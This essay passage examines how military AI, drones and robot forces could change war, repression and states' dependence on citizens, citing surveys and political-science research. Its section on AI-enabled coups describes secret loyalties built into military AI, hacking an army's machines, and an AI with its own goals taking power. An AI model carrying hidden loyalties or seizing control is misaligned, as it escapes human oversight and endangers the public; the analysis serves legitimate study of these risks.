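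The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

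The autonomous defense system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues think a weapon designed for attack would probably have met more principled opposition.

People's views of AI in general predicted their support for its military uses better than their views about killing by machine did. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher, on average. A one-point difference in willingness to use military force went with a 0.17-point difference in support. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions rated the fully autonomous weapon lower than others did, but rated the six uses taken together about the same.

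People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may have wanted their own country to have the technology because they expected rivals to build it. If so, campaigns that warn of AI's dangers might not turn people against military AI.

These surveys show what people think of the weapons, not whether they would support more wars. The nine-country survey also left out Russia, Ukraine and Israel, where people have more direct experience of the subject.

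Autonomous weapons might weaken accountability even if people accept them. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on Americans, with weapons ranging from full human control to full autonomy. Participants' trust in the weapons' reliability hardly changed with autonomy, but the more autonomous the weapon, the less they blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. This seems fair to the operator, who had less control. The political effect of this reduced blame depends on whether people then blame the leader who sent the weapon or treat the deaths as a technical fault.

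### When the enemy destroys a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had crossed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and one of the pilots died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions.

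Lin-Greenberg uses this contrast to introduce his theory that drones can help control escalation. Leaders may use drones more often, but they face less pressure to retaliate when they lose one. Drones can also calm a crisis by collecting information that makes leaders less likely to misjudge what the other side is doing.

The United States behaved similarly during the Cold War. It usually refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even after those countries displayed the wreckage in their capitals. It responded more often when it lost a crewed aircraft, though usually only with a strongly worded diplomatic message. When North Korea shot down a US Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people aboard, the United States assembled a large force nearby but did not attack.

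US relations with Iran provide a more recent comparison. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump prepared a strike and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it held responsible. Days later, after a crowd attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

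Such pairs of events differ in many ways besides whether anyone died. The Russian jet was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, and Russia could not have hidden its loss as easily as the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg's experiments are better evidence because he could keep the rest of the scenario the same. Participants in his surveys and wargames decided how to respond after an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They escalated less after the loss of a drone, which again supported his theory.

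He expects more military confrontations but expects few to escalate. Whether the world becomes safer depends on the size of each effect. The table compares a government that flies 10 crewed missions a year near a rival's coast with one that flies 50 drone missions. It assumes that drones are easier to shoot down than crewed planes and rivals are less reluctant to do it.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones, retaliation very rare | Drones, retaliation less rare |
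|---|---|---|---|
| Missions per year | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Share lost | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Aircraft lost per year | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a loss leads to serious fighting | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Serious fights per year | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In this example, drones reduce serious fighting only if fewer than 2 percent of drone losses lead to it. Lin-Greenberg's claim about restraint applies when a drone flies a mission that a crewed aircraft would otherwise have flown. If governments use drones mainly for missions they would never have risked a pilot on, even a small chance of escalation from each loss adds to the total risk.

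The theory also covers little of a drone attack's effect on its victims' side. Russia could ignore the loss of its drone, but a government whose citizens die in a drone strike has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had dropped the bomb. Drones reduce one side's demand for revenge by keeping its people safe. The side with drones may be able to keep attacking indefinitely if its enemy has few ways to strike back.

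### Whether machines make major wars more likely

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND, 2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, models a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefits of going to war.

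Any of these changes could tip a close decision toward war. Suppose a leader values control of the third country at 100, has a 40 percent chance of winning and expects a war to cost 45. The expected gain of 40 is less than the cost, so the leader stays at peace. The leader would attack if robots raised the chance of winning to 50 percent, cut the cost to 35 or brought political benefits worth 10 at home.

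None of these effects is certain. The defender can buy robots too, which could restore the original odds. The dissertation recommends that the United States use new technology to improve its chances of winning and to make mobilizing cheaper, rather than to make fighting cheaper. An aggressor may doubt that a distant protector will bother to send an army, so forces that are easy to send may deter an attack better.

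The dissertation also tested whether using robots would change Russian public support for a military intervention. Robots had no significant effect, and moral arguments influenced opinion the most. This is evidence against the idea that robots make interventions more popular, at least in the survey's scenario. Russians may have doubted that robots would replace soldiers, or they may have cared more about whether the intervention was right. The result also doesn't rule out a small effect. The other two ways robots could encourage war, better odds and lower economic costs, do not depend on public opinion.

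RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak have also questioned whether AI will lead to major wars at all. Their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which RAND summarized in 2025, examines six possible causes. One is lower human and material losses from aggression. The others are sudden shifts in power, attacks meant to prevent such shifts, social upheaval that leaders try to direct at foreigners, accidents, and bad advice from AI systems.

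Burdette and his co-authors consider all six unlikely to lead directly to a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons would still discourage aggression. Human oversight and international institutions reduce the danger further. These are good reasons to expect that cheaper armies would not by themselves cause a war between nuclear powers. They apply less well when a strong state attacks a weak state that has no nuclear weapons and may have no powerful allies.

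Accidents could start a war that no government chose. Horowitz (2026) lists several ways AI could worsen a crisis, including machine errors, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of chances for people to stop and think. He argues that the risk depends largely on whether nuclear-armed states trust their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. A government confident in those forces has less reason to let machines respond faster than people can follow.

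AI could also make war more likely by making it harder to judge who would win. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and his colleagues, looks at how AI might change the basic contests within a war. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, the report suggests that armies could use AI to hide. Software could coordinate large numbers of decoys, produce fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. If hiding improves faster than finding, governments will know less about each other's strength, and the calming effect that Lin-Greenberg expects from surveillance drones could disappear.

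### How far machines have replaced soldiers

Machines have taken over much of the killing in Ukraine but much less of the fighting that puts soldiers in danger. By 2025, Ukrainian officials estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. People flew most of those drones by remote control, but some could guide themselves over the last stretch to a target a person had chosen, which helped when the enemy jammed their signals. According to Jungherr and colleagues, autonomous drones and ground robots had become an important feature of the war and a source of tactical advantage by 2026.

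A few attacks have involved no soldiers at the point of contact. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots. In July 2025, another brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the same way. Ground robots also do two of the most dangerous jobs in the war, carrying ammunition to the front and bringing wounded soldiers back.

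Ukraine and Russia both use huge numbers of drones, but their armies still need large numbers of people. Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25 in 2024 and remained short of infantry. Russia still relies on volunteers it recruits with large bonuses. An army needs infantry to hold a trench, search a building or take over a position after robots have cleared it. Drones need people to fly, repair and supply them, and those people are targets for enemy drones.

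In Ukraine, drones have mostly supplemented soldiers. They have also made the front deadlier, because both sides use them to hunt people. The war is still far from one without human losses, in which a government would not have to worry about its soldiers' families.

The American strikes on Iran in 2026 show a different use of AI. According to reports that Jungherr and colleagues cite, AI helped select targets and let the United States hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. Using AI this way replaces some work by intelligence analysts, who were already in little danger. It may let a country fight a larger air war with the same staff, but it does not explain why few Americans died, which had more to do with fighting from the air against an enemy with weak defenses.

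Machines could replace many more people if one person could direct a large group of them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that warfare will probably shift over the next several decades to swarms of autonomous drones in the air, at sea and on land. In Ukraine, more drones have usually required more operators, but swarms could let an army grow without recruiting many more people.

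Even then, a robot army might not be cheap. Gartzke noted in 2019 that robots were still expensive and that people were still cheaper for many unskilled jobs. Drones have become much cheaper since the early military models, but competing states can spend the savings on more drones. If two rivals each spend $10 billion on a million drones and the price then halves, each can buy two million for the same money. If both do, their chances of winning stay the same, and a war would destroy just as much wealth as before.

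The savings from replacing soldiers with machines last longer against an enemy that cannot keep up. A rich country with cheap drones can attack a poor one while spending little and losing few of its own people, much as the United States has done in Yemen and Somalia. Against an equal, it would have to keep replacing its losses for as long as the enemy could replace its own, and its factories would become some of the enemy's most valuable targets.

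## Police and soldiers who can refuse orders

A ruler who sends drones abroad instead of soldiers may still need soldiers at home to guard the palace, arrest opponents and stop crowds from taking over the capital. These soldiers can refuse, and a long or unpopular war may make them more likely to. In March 1917, during Russia's third year in the First World War, troops in Petrograd who had orders to fire on demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

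### Why rulers are wary of their own armies

In most dictatorships, the police and secret police handle everyday repression, but they do not have enough people or equipment to stop tens of thousands of protesters. A dictator needs the army for that. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, explains that the weapons, money and privileges that help soldiers put down a revolt also help them overthrow the ruler. He calls this a moral hazard because soldiers who are given power to protect the ruler can use it to serve themselves.

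A ruler who seldom needs to use soldiers against the public can keep the army weak and obedient. Tunisia's presidents did this for half a century by relying on the police, keeping the army small and badly equipped, and barring soldiers from politics, including membership in the ruling party.

A ruler who cannot survive without soldiers has to accept their terms. In 1936, Cuba's president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, vetoed a bill to expand the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it feared a coup. The next president did what the army wanted.

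When the threat from the public is moderate, soldiers and the government bargain. Soldiers threaten to intervene, and the government defies them to find out whether they mean it. Neither side wants a coup, but one of them may push too far. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, expects armies to intervene most often at this level of threat, because soldiers have little leverage when the threat is small and can get what they want without a coup when it is very large. Data from many countries support this prediction.

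About two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military, according to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016). Relying on the secret police does not make a dictator safe. Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski argue in *Preventive Repression* (2018) that security agents can also exploit a ruler, by gaining political influence or through corruption.

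### Tunisia and Syria in 2011

When protests overwhelmed the Tunisian police in January 2011, President Ben Ali ordered the army to help them. According to Svolik, the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused, and Ben Ali fled the country. Keeping the army weak had protected him from a coup, but it also left his officers with few privileges to lose if he fell.

Syrian officers had much more to lose. The army had dominated politics since Hafez al-Assad took power in 1970, and it ran its own businesses. The Assads also favored fellow Alawites, a religious minority, for important security posts, and those officers could expect to fall with the regime. When protests began in 2011, many conscripts deserted, but most senior officers stayed loyal and attacked the protesters, and a civil war followed.

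That loyalty ended in late 2024, after 13 years of war, when poorly paid Syrian soldiers abandoned their posts as rebels advanced. Hafez's son and successor, Bashar, fled to Russia less than two weeks after the advance began.

Privileges do not guarantee loyalty. Egypt's army was powerful and ran many businesses, but it let President Mubarak fall in 2011. Svolik thought its commanders were gambling that they could keep their position under a new government. Two years later, the army overthrew Mubarak's elected successor.

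Bahrain's monarchy survived an uprising in 2011 with help from 1,200 Saudi troops. Rulers have long used outsiders as guards, partly because outsiders are less likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd. Robots have no such ties, and a ruler who owned enough robots would not have to ask a neighbor for troops.

### How often defections decide the outcome

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compares 323 nonviolent and violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or gain independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Security forces defected on a large scale, meaning they stopped carrying out orders, in 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones.

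Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. This figure compares odds, so the chance of success rises by much less than a factor of 46. If a campaign without defections had a one-in-three chance of success, or odds of 1 to 2, multiplying those odds by 46 would give 23 to 1, or a 96 percent chance, about three times as high.

Even that may overstate the effect, because soldiers may defect when they see that a movement is about to win. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they cannot establish causation from their data. They expected peaceful protest to produce more defections than armed revolt because it threatens soldiers less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

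Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections. Officials, workers and business owners can also stop cooperating. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that this happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989, even though the securityforces did not defect. A ruler with robot police that obeyed every order could therefore still fall if train crews and tax officials stopped working.

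The success rate of peaceful uprisings fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to less than 34 percent in the 2010s, according to Chenoweth (2020) in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*. One possible reason is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. An interview in Epicenter, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, attributes the decline to "smart repression", as governments have caught up with activists' use of the internet.

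Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it involved only 1.3 percent. Recent movements have also relied more on demonstrations than on strikes, which disrupt a government more. Chenoweth said in an interview with the Belfer Center that large numbers matter because they can change the loyalties of the people a regime relies on. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. Police officers may be less willing to fire into a crowd that could include their own children.

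### Facial recognition and protest in China

If the police can stop a protest while it is small, soldiers never have to decide whether to obey an order to fire on a crowd. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese police stop protests early. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. For each quarter and each prefecture, an administrative area smaller than a province, they compared these reports with local police contracts for facial-recognition AI.

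Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. When Beraja and colleagues used only the variation in unrest predicted by local weather, the estimate was between 0.35 and 0.38, which suggests that the unrest caused the purchases.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. The researchers checked whether weather that favored unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI.

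One standard deviation more AI reduced the number of extra incidents that such weather brought by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

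Although the weather was random, the police had already chosen how much AI to buy, and places that bought more may have differed in ways the study could not measure. The estimate for AI without cameras is also fairly imprecise. The data come from news reports, so some of the apparent fall in unrest could reflect less reporting, although the pattern was similar for kinds of unrest that censors probably treat differently.

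Beraja and colleagues studied local incidents, most of which police could handle, so their results do not show whether soldiers would obey orders during a national uprising. The researchers also do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI may therefore already be reducing the number of people whose cooperation a government needs to control its public, although officers still have to make the arrests and can refuse to.

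### Seizing power with few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Today, the leader of a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part, and any of them might refuse or warn the government. If a plotter must approach 20 officers and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting the plot, the plot has a 36 percent chance of staying secret. If the plotter needs only three, the chance rises to 86 percent.

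Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove the need for helpers. A president or general could insist on military AI that obeys him personally, perhaps by arguing during a crisis that a commander needs immediate obedience. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack the army's machines or plan a more conventional coup. They would not have to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units did not intervene.

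These scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and hacking. Most also require machines that can fully replace soldiers, which the drones and ground robots in Ukraine cannot yet do. Davidson and his co-authors judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to hide a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system. They expect this to become easier once AI does most of the work of building new AI, because fewer people will be watching.

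Designers could also build refusal into the machines. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several companies, and that no one person control enough of it to seize power. An army may resist weapons that can refuse illegal orders, because they may also refuse legal ones by mistake.

Even if these safeguards worked, they might do little to prevent wars. A machine designed to refuse orders to arrest the legislature could still obey a lawful order to invade another country, however many citizens objected. Human soldiers, by contrast, sometimes refuse to fight even when a war is legal. In 1917, many French soldiers refused to take part in any more attacks they thought hopeless.

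### How safety from revolt could make war more likely

A ruler with machines that always obey would have less to fear from losing a war. Suppose a ruler values staying in office at 100 and has an even chance of winning a war. Victory would be worth 20, but defeat would raise the chance of being overthrown by 30 percentage points, a loss of 30. The ruler stays at peace, because the expected gain from war is 10 and the expected loss is 15. If machines could put down most revolts, so that defeat raised the chance of being overthrown by only 10 points, the expected loss would fall to 5 and the ruler would go to war.

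This effect should be larger for autocrats if defeat shortens their time in office more than it does for democratic leaders, as Chiozza and Goemans found. But a victorious enemy could still remove a leader who was safe from his own people.

Loyal machines could also make a dictator's army more dangerous to other countries. A ruler who fears a coup may keep the army weak, as Tunisia's presidents did, or promote officers for loyalty instead of skill. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Saddam Hussein's tight control of his generals weakened the Iraqi army in the war with Iran. After serious setbacks in 1986, he gave some commanders more freedom and better training, and their units fought much more effectively. A ruler whose army could not turn on him could make it strong from the start.

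### Whether leaders fight to stay in power

A leader in trouble at home may start a conflict abroad to distract people or unite them against an enemy. Political scientists call this diversionary war. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that the intended audience depends on who could remove the leader. A president facing an election needs to impress voters, but a dictator who fears a coup has to think about the army.

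A leader who was safe from both groups would not need a diversion. Suppose a leader who values office at 100 has a 40 percent chance of losing it this year. A war would reduce that chance to 25 percent, which is worth 15 to the leader, and its drawbacks would amount to 10, so the leader fights. If machines that always follow orders had already cut the chance to 5 percent, even a war that removed the danger would be worth only 5, less than its drawbacks, and the leader would stay at peace.

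Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands is the best-known example. On March 30, 1982, police broke up a large protest against the military government in Buenos Aires. Argentine troops landed three days later, and cheering crowds soon filled the square where people had protested. But the junta had begun planning the invasion months before the protest, and Argentina had claimed the islands since the nineteenth century, so the protest can't fully explain the invasion.

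An army can make it dangerous for a leader to deal with a failed war, as happened in Pakistan. In 1998, a year after a landslide election victory, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif was popular enough to force the army chief to resign. In 1999 the army sent troops into the Kargil area of Indian-controlled Kashmir, and Pakistan lost the resulting conflict. Sharif, by then less popular, tried to dismiss the new army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew him. Svolik argues that elected governments can use popular support to discourage coups, so a leader who stops needing the public could also lose some protection against the army. Replacing soldiers with loyal machines would reduce the need for that protection.

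Statistical studies disagree about how common diversionary conflicts are. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job found in 1986 that domestic politics strongly influenced when American presidents used force, but James Meernik and Peter Waterman found little evidence of this a decade later. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis found no consistent link between domestic trouble and international disputes in 18 industrial democracies. In 2003 Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises.

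Other governments may avoid giving a struggling leader an excuse to fight, so the records could show few diversionary conflicts even if many leaders would have welcomed one. A leader in trouble may also need the army at home, and a war may not make him more popular. Most Americans did not support the 2026 war in Iran even when it began.

If diversionary wars are rare, making leaders safe from revolt would prevent few wars. Leaders' loss of fear could matter more. Valenzuela Correa and Smith's findings on long-serving autocrats suggest this, although those autocrats still relied on human supporters.

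### Depending on whoever builds the machines

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would need engineers to design, update and repair them. This could recreate the problem in Svolik's model, because an engineer who can make a robot army obey the ruler may also be able to make it obey someone else. A few engineers are easier to watch and reward than 100,000 soldiers, but each engineer could do much more harm than a single soldier.

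Legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) doubts that rulers will be able to control autonomous AI. He argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the law works by holding people and companies responsible for what they do, but that an AI system is not a legal person and punishment cannot deter it. As governments build such systems into surveillance and defense, he expects them to lose control of functions they can no longer do without. He considers authoritarian states "just as vulnerable" as democracies, much as a strict government cannot stop pollution from blowing across its border.

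Veitch argues mainly from legal theory and analogy, and he does not describe a government that has lost control in this way. A state can still punish the company that supplies an AI system, and autocrats face few legal limits on how. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after criticizing financial regulators in 2020. But such threats are useful only if the ruler can tell that something is wrong with the system.

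That may be difficult for someone who has just seized power with AI. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that such a person has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself.

Buying from many suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to control the ruler. More than 1,000 Chinese facial-recognition firms have won government contracts, so the police can replace a company that causes trouble. Davidson and his co-authors expect the most advanced AI to come from very few companies because it is expensive to develop. A government that relied on one of them for its army would have much less choice of supplier.

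Governments that cannot build their own machines would have to buy them abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to begin exporting after they won a police contract in an area with recent unrest. A ruler who imported robot police could put down protests without the help of his own people, but the supplier or its government might be able to cut off software updates and spare parts.

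Suppliers might also restrain a war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he feared the attack would escalate the war. A company that provided both a country's soldiers and its communications would have far more influence over when that country could fight. But the company might not share the public's view of a war, and might profit from one that most citizens opposed.

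## Whether AI would free states from their citizens, and what would follow for war

A ruler whose machines reliably followed orders would need few soldiers and police but would still have to pay for the machines. Most governments get much of their money by taxing people's work. If AI did most of that work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies or with profits from AI they owned. Ordinary people would then supply little of the money or force needed for war.

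### Two arguments that states would stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues call one route to this outcome gradual disempowerment. In their account, companies, officials and generals hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. People end up with little influence over the economy, culture or government without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where democracy came about two generations after autocrats invested in education. A government funded by AI profits would have less to gain from educating people and less to lose from taking away their rights. Its leaders might go along with the change even if they disliked it, because a country that kept its human soldiers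 and officials could fall behind rivals that replaced theirs with AI.

A state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this redistribution could solve an economic problem but create a political one, because people living on the payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI to oil. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those in power, by voting or by revolting. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any job a person can, would remove the first reason and could weaken the second. Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and never replaced soldiers and civil servants.

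Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share more of the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

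Oman shows that a government can do without its citizens' taxes and still treat them fairly well, which some accounts of the curse overlook. For example, *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

### How closely AI income would resemble oil

An oil state needs few workers to produce its income, and a state that relied on AI income might need even fewer if machines replaced workers throughout the economy. For now, though, AI companies sell to businesses and people who earn most of their money through human work. An oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people are poor, but a state whose AI companies sold mainly at home would need customers there with money, at least until machines bought most of what other machines made.

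AI income is also easier to move than oil income. Governments could take over oil fields in the 1970s because oil companies couldn't move the fields. Irwin and colleagues point out that technology companies already avoid tax by transferring ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries. Data centers and power plants are harder to move, so a government could still seize or tax them, but it would probably have to treat AI companies more carefully than oil states treated Western oil companies.

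Oil states hire foreign engineers and need foreign buyers. A state that relied on AI instead of its citizens would need advanced chips, most of which are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. An oil well can produce for decades, but a data center needs new chips every few years to remain competitive. A state that couldn't make its own chips might stop depending on its taxpayers but come to depend on a foreign supplier.

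Income from AI might not be a rent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish rents from the normal return to capital, the profit investors need in order to invest. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, but taxing normal returns does discourage it. If many companies offered equally good AI, competition would push prices down toward costs and leave little rent to tax. The rents might go instead to the owners of something scarcer, such as land, energy or chip factories.

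Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic countries did not. The United States had elections and a broad tax system long before it had AI, much as Norway did before it had oil. China, which has many of the other leading AI companies, has no competitive national elections.

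However, Norway never stopped needing its people. In 2023 it got 45 percent of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), and Norwegians staffed its army, police and ministries. So although its success is good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, it is weak evidence of how a democracy would behave if it could run without its people.

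### Voters, owners and AI companies

Critics of the intelligence curse can reply that voters would still have formal power and could elect a government that taxed AI companies. The state could force the companies to pay, as it can now. The companies' owners would also need the state, since their claim to a data center is worth little unless courts and police enforce it.

Retired people show that a group can keep its influence without working. They pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, but pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, partly because retired people vote. That influence may also depend on workers and soldiers, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. If nobody worked or served, citizens would have only their votes, and those would count only as long as the people who controlled the machines that replaced workers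 and soldiers respected elections.

Even secure voting rights would preserve only half of Kant's argument. He expected citizens to be cautious about war because they had a say in it and bore its burdens. Voters with a guaranteed income and an army of machines would still have a say but would escape most of the burdens. They might still oppose a war on moral grounds, as participants did in Weeks and Tomz's experiments, but they would have less reason to examine its costs.

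Another reply is that the government would still depend on someone, probably the AI companies. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe how quickly these companies moved into military work. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still banned using its models to develop weapons. Later that year Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to supply AI to US defense agencies through partners. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons. So far, these companies have mostly competed for military business, which gives the government a choice of suppliers.

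If a few owners became the people a leader had to satisfy, their willingness to go to war would depend on what they stood to lose. Jackson and Morelli's measure of political bias here is the owners' share of the spoils divided by their share of the country's wealth. Owners who held 40 percent of the wealth and would get 20 percent of the spoils would have a bias of 0.5, and would be more cautious than the country as a whole. Owners with 5 percent of the wealth and the same share of the spoils would have a bias of 4, and would be more willing to fight. The owners of a company with customers around the world and data centers within range of enemy missiles might therefore resist a war that the owners of an arms maker would welcome. Neither group would necessarily care much about deaths among people their company did not employ.

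### How much governments depend on workers now

Rich countries still rely heavily on people's earnings. The table shows where several of them got their tax revenue in 2023, in percent, based on the OECD figures. These don't cover China because it is not an OECD member.

| Country | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | The two together | Corporate income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
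| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 64.8 | 6.0 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 8.6 |
| Japan | 18.3 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 13.9 |
| France | 21.5 | 33.2 | 54.7 | 5.4 |
| United Kingdom | 30.2 | 19.1 | 49.3 | 9.7 |
| Norway | 23.0 | 22.2 | 45.2 | 28.8 |
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 11.9 |

The combined figures overstate dependence on workers, because people also pay income tax on pensions, investments and their own businesses. In a separate chapter on 29 countries, the OECD (2025) estimated that employees' pay produced 60 to 80 percent of personal income tax in 15 countries and more than 80 percent in nine. Applying the 60-to-80 percent range to the OECD average suggests that taxes on employees' pay supply roughly 40 to 45 percent of all tax revenue.

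That dependence has recently grown in many countries. Between 2023 and 2024, personal income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 OECD countries with data, and social security contributions rose in 26. In 2025, taxes on an average single worker reached 35.1 percent of the cost of employing them, the highest level since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

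Drago and Laine suggest watching for when government revenue starts to resemble that of Norway, which gets about 30 percent from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 percent. Corporate taxes rose from 12.3 percent of tax revenue in 2000 to an average of 17.3 percent across 135 countries and territories in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). But AI could not have had much effect on company profits for much of that period.

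It is unclear how much AI will change the wider economy. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of its effect on global GDP range from 1 to 45 percent. They also cite early research that found harm to young workers, but not experienced ones, in the jobs most exposed to AI. If the damage stayed within entry-level jobs, tax revenue would change slowly.

ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, thinks a collapse of the tax base is highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move to new jobs, as they did after earlier technological changes (ITIF 2026). It also modeled how far workers' share of national income would have to fall before tax revenue declined.

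A government can become less dependent on its workers for revenue even if their pay doesn't fall. Suppose an economy produces 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the government taxes all income at 30 percent. Workers pay 18 of the 30 it collects. If AI triples the economy while workers still earn 60, they still pay 18, but the government now collects 90. Their share of revenue has fallen from 60 to 20 percent.

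*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the extreme case, in which AGI can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. In this model, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, but the economy grows so much faster than wages that workers' share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo lists policing and national security among the work that machines would eventually do, so the same process could also end a government's dependence on human soldiers and police.

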